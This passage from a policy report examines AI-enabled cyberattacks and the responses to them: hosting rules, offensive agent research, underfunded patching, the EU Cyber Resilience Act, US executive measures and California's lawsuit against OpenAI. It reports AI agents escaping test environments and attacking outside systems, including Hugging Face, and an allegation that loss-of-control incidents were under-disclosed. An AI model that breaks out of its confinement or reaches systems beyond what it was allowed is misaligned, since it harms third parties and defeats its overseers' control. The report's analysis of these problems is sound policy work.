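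Rules for the companies that host models may be easier to enforce. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, be required to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The largest open-weight models need powerful servers, which many criminals would rent. Epoch's researchers ran their Firefox attacks through commercial hosts, and none of the hosts stopped them, so monitoring could improve a lot. Criminals could still use stolen servers or a host in a country that ignores the rules, and the rules would not cover smaller models that run on a personal computer.

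### Teaching agents to attack

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build their own attacking agents to learn how AI attacks will work before criminals carry them out.

They propose three steps. Researchers would first create tests that cover a whole attack, because the tests available in early 2026 left out important stages, such as combining several exploits. They would then train agents to find flaws in real software instead of following a fixed procedure. Finally, rules would confine these agents to audited cyber ranges. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want testers to look for early warnings of what attackers will soon be able to do.

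Events since February show how difficult that confinement is. OpenAI's agents got out of a hacking test in July and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude reached other organizations' systems from its own tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A thief who stole an agent trained to attack would also have a ready-made weapon.

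These are reasons to isolate the ranges much better, but they don't refute the proposal, since software makers need to find flaws before criminals do. The more practical problem is that maintainers already have thousands of reported flaws to fix, and better attacking agents will find more. Money for these agents will achieve little without money for repairs.

### Why hardening gets too little money

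A software maker decides how much to spend on security, but its customers suffer most of the losses. Suppose $2 million of extra testing would save 5,000 customers $2,000 each, or $10 million in total. The testing is worthwhile for society, but if customers can't tell that the product is safer, they won't pay more for it, and the maker loses $2 million. Software licenses also usually limit what customers can recover after a breach.

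Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. When buyers can't judge quality, sellers have little reason to provide it. The hospital may also underinvest in security. If a gang steals its records, much of the harm falls on patients, and neighboring hospitals have to take its ambulances, so an administrator who counts only the hospital's own losses will spend too little on preventing the theft.

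Thousands of companies benefit when open-source software is repaired, but each can leave somebody else to pay for it. The work often falls to volunteers. According to Aspen Digital, most of the new joint projects for scanning and patching open-source code give maintainers no say in how the projects are run.

Schools have even less to spend than hospitals. A school with one technician can't watch its network overnight, and even free software takes time to install and maintain. The open letter OpenAI published in August asks governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable AI tools and hands-on support. It doesn't mention schools, which were among the organizations exposed when attackers broke into PaperCut servers that month.

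Narayanan and Kapoor refer to a legal principle that could help, under which the duty to prevent a harm goes to whoever can do so most cheaply. The duty would fall on the maker for a flaw in widely used software, because the maker can fix it once for everyone, and on the developer for an AI agent that escapes from a test. For a default password, it would usually fall on the organization using the device, unless the maker can remove the default.

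### The sums so far

Anthropic's support for defenders totals up to $139 million: up to $100 million for Project Glasswing, $4 million in donations and $35 million for its new Defender Advantage Fund. About 97% of this is in credits for using Claude, which can pay for scanning code and drafting patches but give volunteers no income. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value if its prices include a profit. The new fund will support patching in widely used projects, automated scanning and repair that other projects can copy, and designs that resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few larger pilot grants.

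Paying engineers to clear the existing backlog might cost less than the fund's $35 million. On 2 November, 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported weren't known to be patched. If each took an engineer two days, the work would take one person about 40 years and cost $8 million at $200,000 a year. Some of the reports are duplicates, which would lower the cost, but some repairs would take weeks, and few engineers know each project well enough to start immediately. Even at three times the estimate, the total would be $24 million.

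Government funding has also leaned towards finding flaws. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, states a policy of hardening government and private systems (Federal Register, 2026). But the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to look for existing grant money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". Aspen Digital argues that discovery "has stopped being the constraint", and the order's plan to hire more security specialists comes closer to addressing what is scarce.

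Aspen Digital wants the US cybersecurity agency CISA to publish a catalog of useful models and tools, along with worked examples and training. It warns that such a program would only produce noise without people who can check the results. For the same reason, credits are worth most to organizations that already have engineers.

### What the law asks of software makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which took effect in December 2024, is meant to correct software makers' incentives. It covers products with digital elements sold in the EU. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), makers must assess the risks, list the components they use, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates throughout a declared support period. They also can't put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, though this depends on the risk assessment.

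Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, on a schedule of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. They generally don't have to report a newly discovered flaw that nobody has exploited. The Act exempts medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so in Europe it would cover the hospital's print software but not its scanner.

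Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI has already undermined the Act, which requires a maker to assess a product once before selling it and again only after a substantial change. A model might find a serious flaw the week after the assessment. He also cites data on 3,549 vulnerabilities with exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The data cover only flaws that somebody exploited, so the zero median doesn't mean that attackers use half of all flaws immediately.

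His criticism of the one-time assessment is sound, but the duty to fix flaws and send updates continues after the sale, so the Act depends less on that assessment than he suggests. He recommends continuous checks run by AI agents. His employer, Alias Robotics, builds such agents.

### What governments ask of AI developers

American policy on AI developers relies mostly on voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409 set up a framework under which companies can give the government access to their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. The administration hadn't published the framework by 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to do so. Outsiders can't judge whether the reviews are strict without knowing what reviewers look for.

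On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page accord that calls for four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. They should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. If a company let its outside auditor publish the results, the auditor could still supply missing evidence, such as how much misuse the company's monitoring catches.

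California is trying to impose duties through the courts. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but disclosed only 27 of them publicly.

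According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and either order could matter far more. But the case is about how OpenAI contains its own agents, so even a complete win for California might not decide what a developer owes when a customer uses its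 model to attack a hospital.

### What the owners of targets have to do

| Measure | Who should act | Main request | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Fix flaws, send updates, report exploited flaws | Binding, in stages |
| Executive Order 14409's framework | Developers of the most capable models | Let the government review models before release | Voluntary |
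| White House accord | Six AI companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| California's suit | OpenAI | Change its practices, pay penalties, give up profits | Undecided |
| BOD 26-04 | Civilian federal agencies | Fix the most urgent flaws in three days | Binding |
| August open letter | Organizations, security companies, governments and AI companies | Fix weaknesses, provide money and tools | None |

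The open letter's heaviest demands are on the organizations that own the targets. It calls on them to treat defense as an emergency that takes priority over everything except critical business operations. Where patching a system would disrupt essential services, they should protect it another way and check that the protection works. The letter calls on security companies to measure progress by how many organizations they protect and how quickly they contain attacks, which would be more informative than counting products sold or flaws found. It also calls for "significant funding" from AI companies but doesn't specify an amount.

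Hospitals already have legal duties to manage security risks. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires them to assess risks to electronic health records and protect those records. In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires many healthcare providers to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. Regulators can fine organizations that don't comply, but if a hospital fails to monitor its network because it can't afford the staff, a fine would leave it with less money to hire them.
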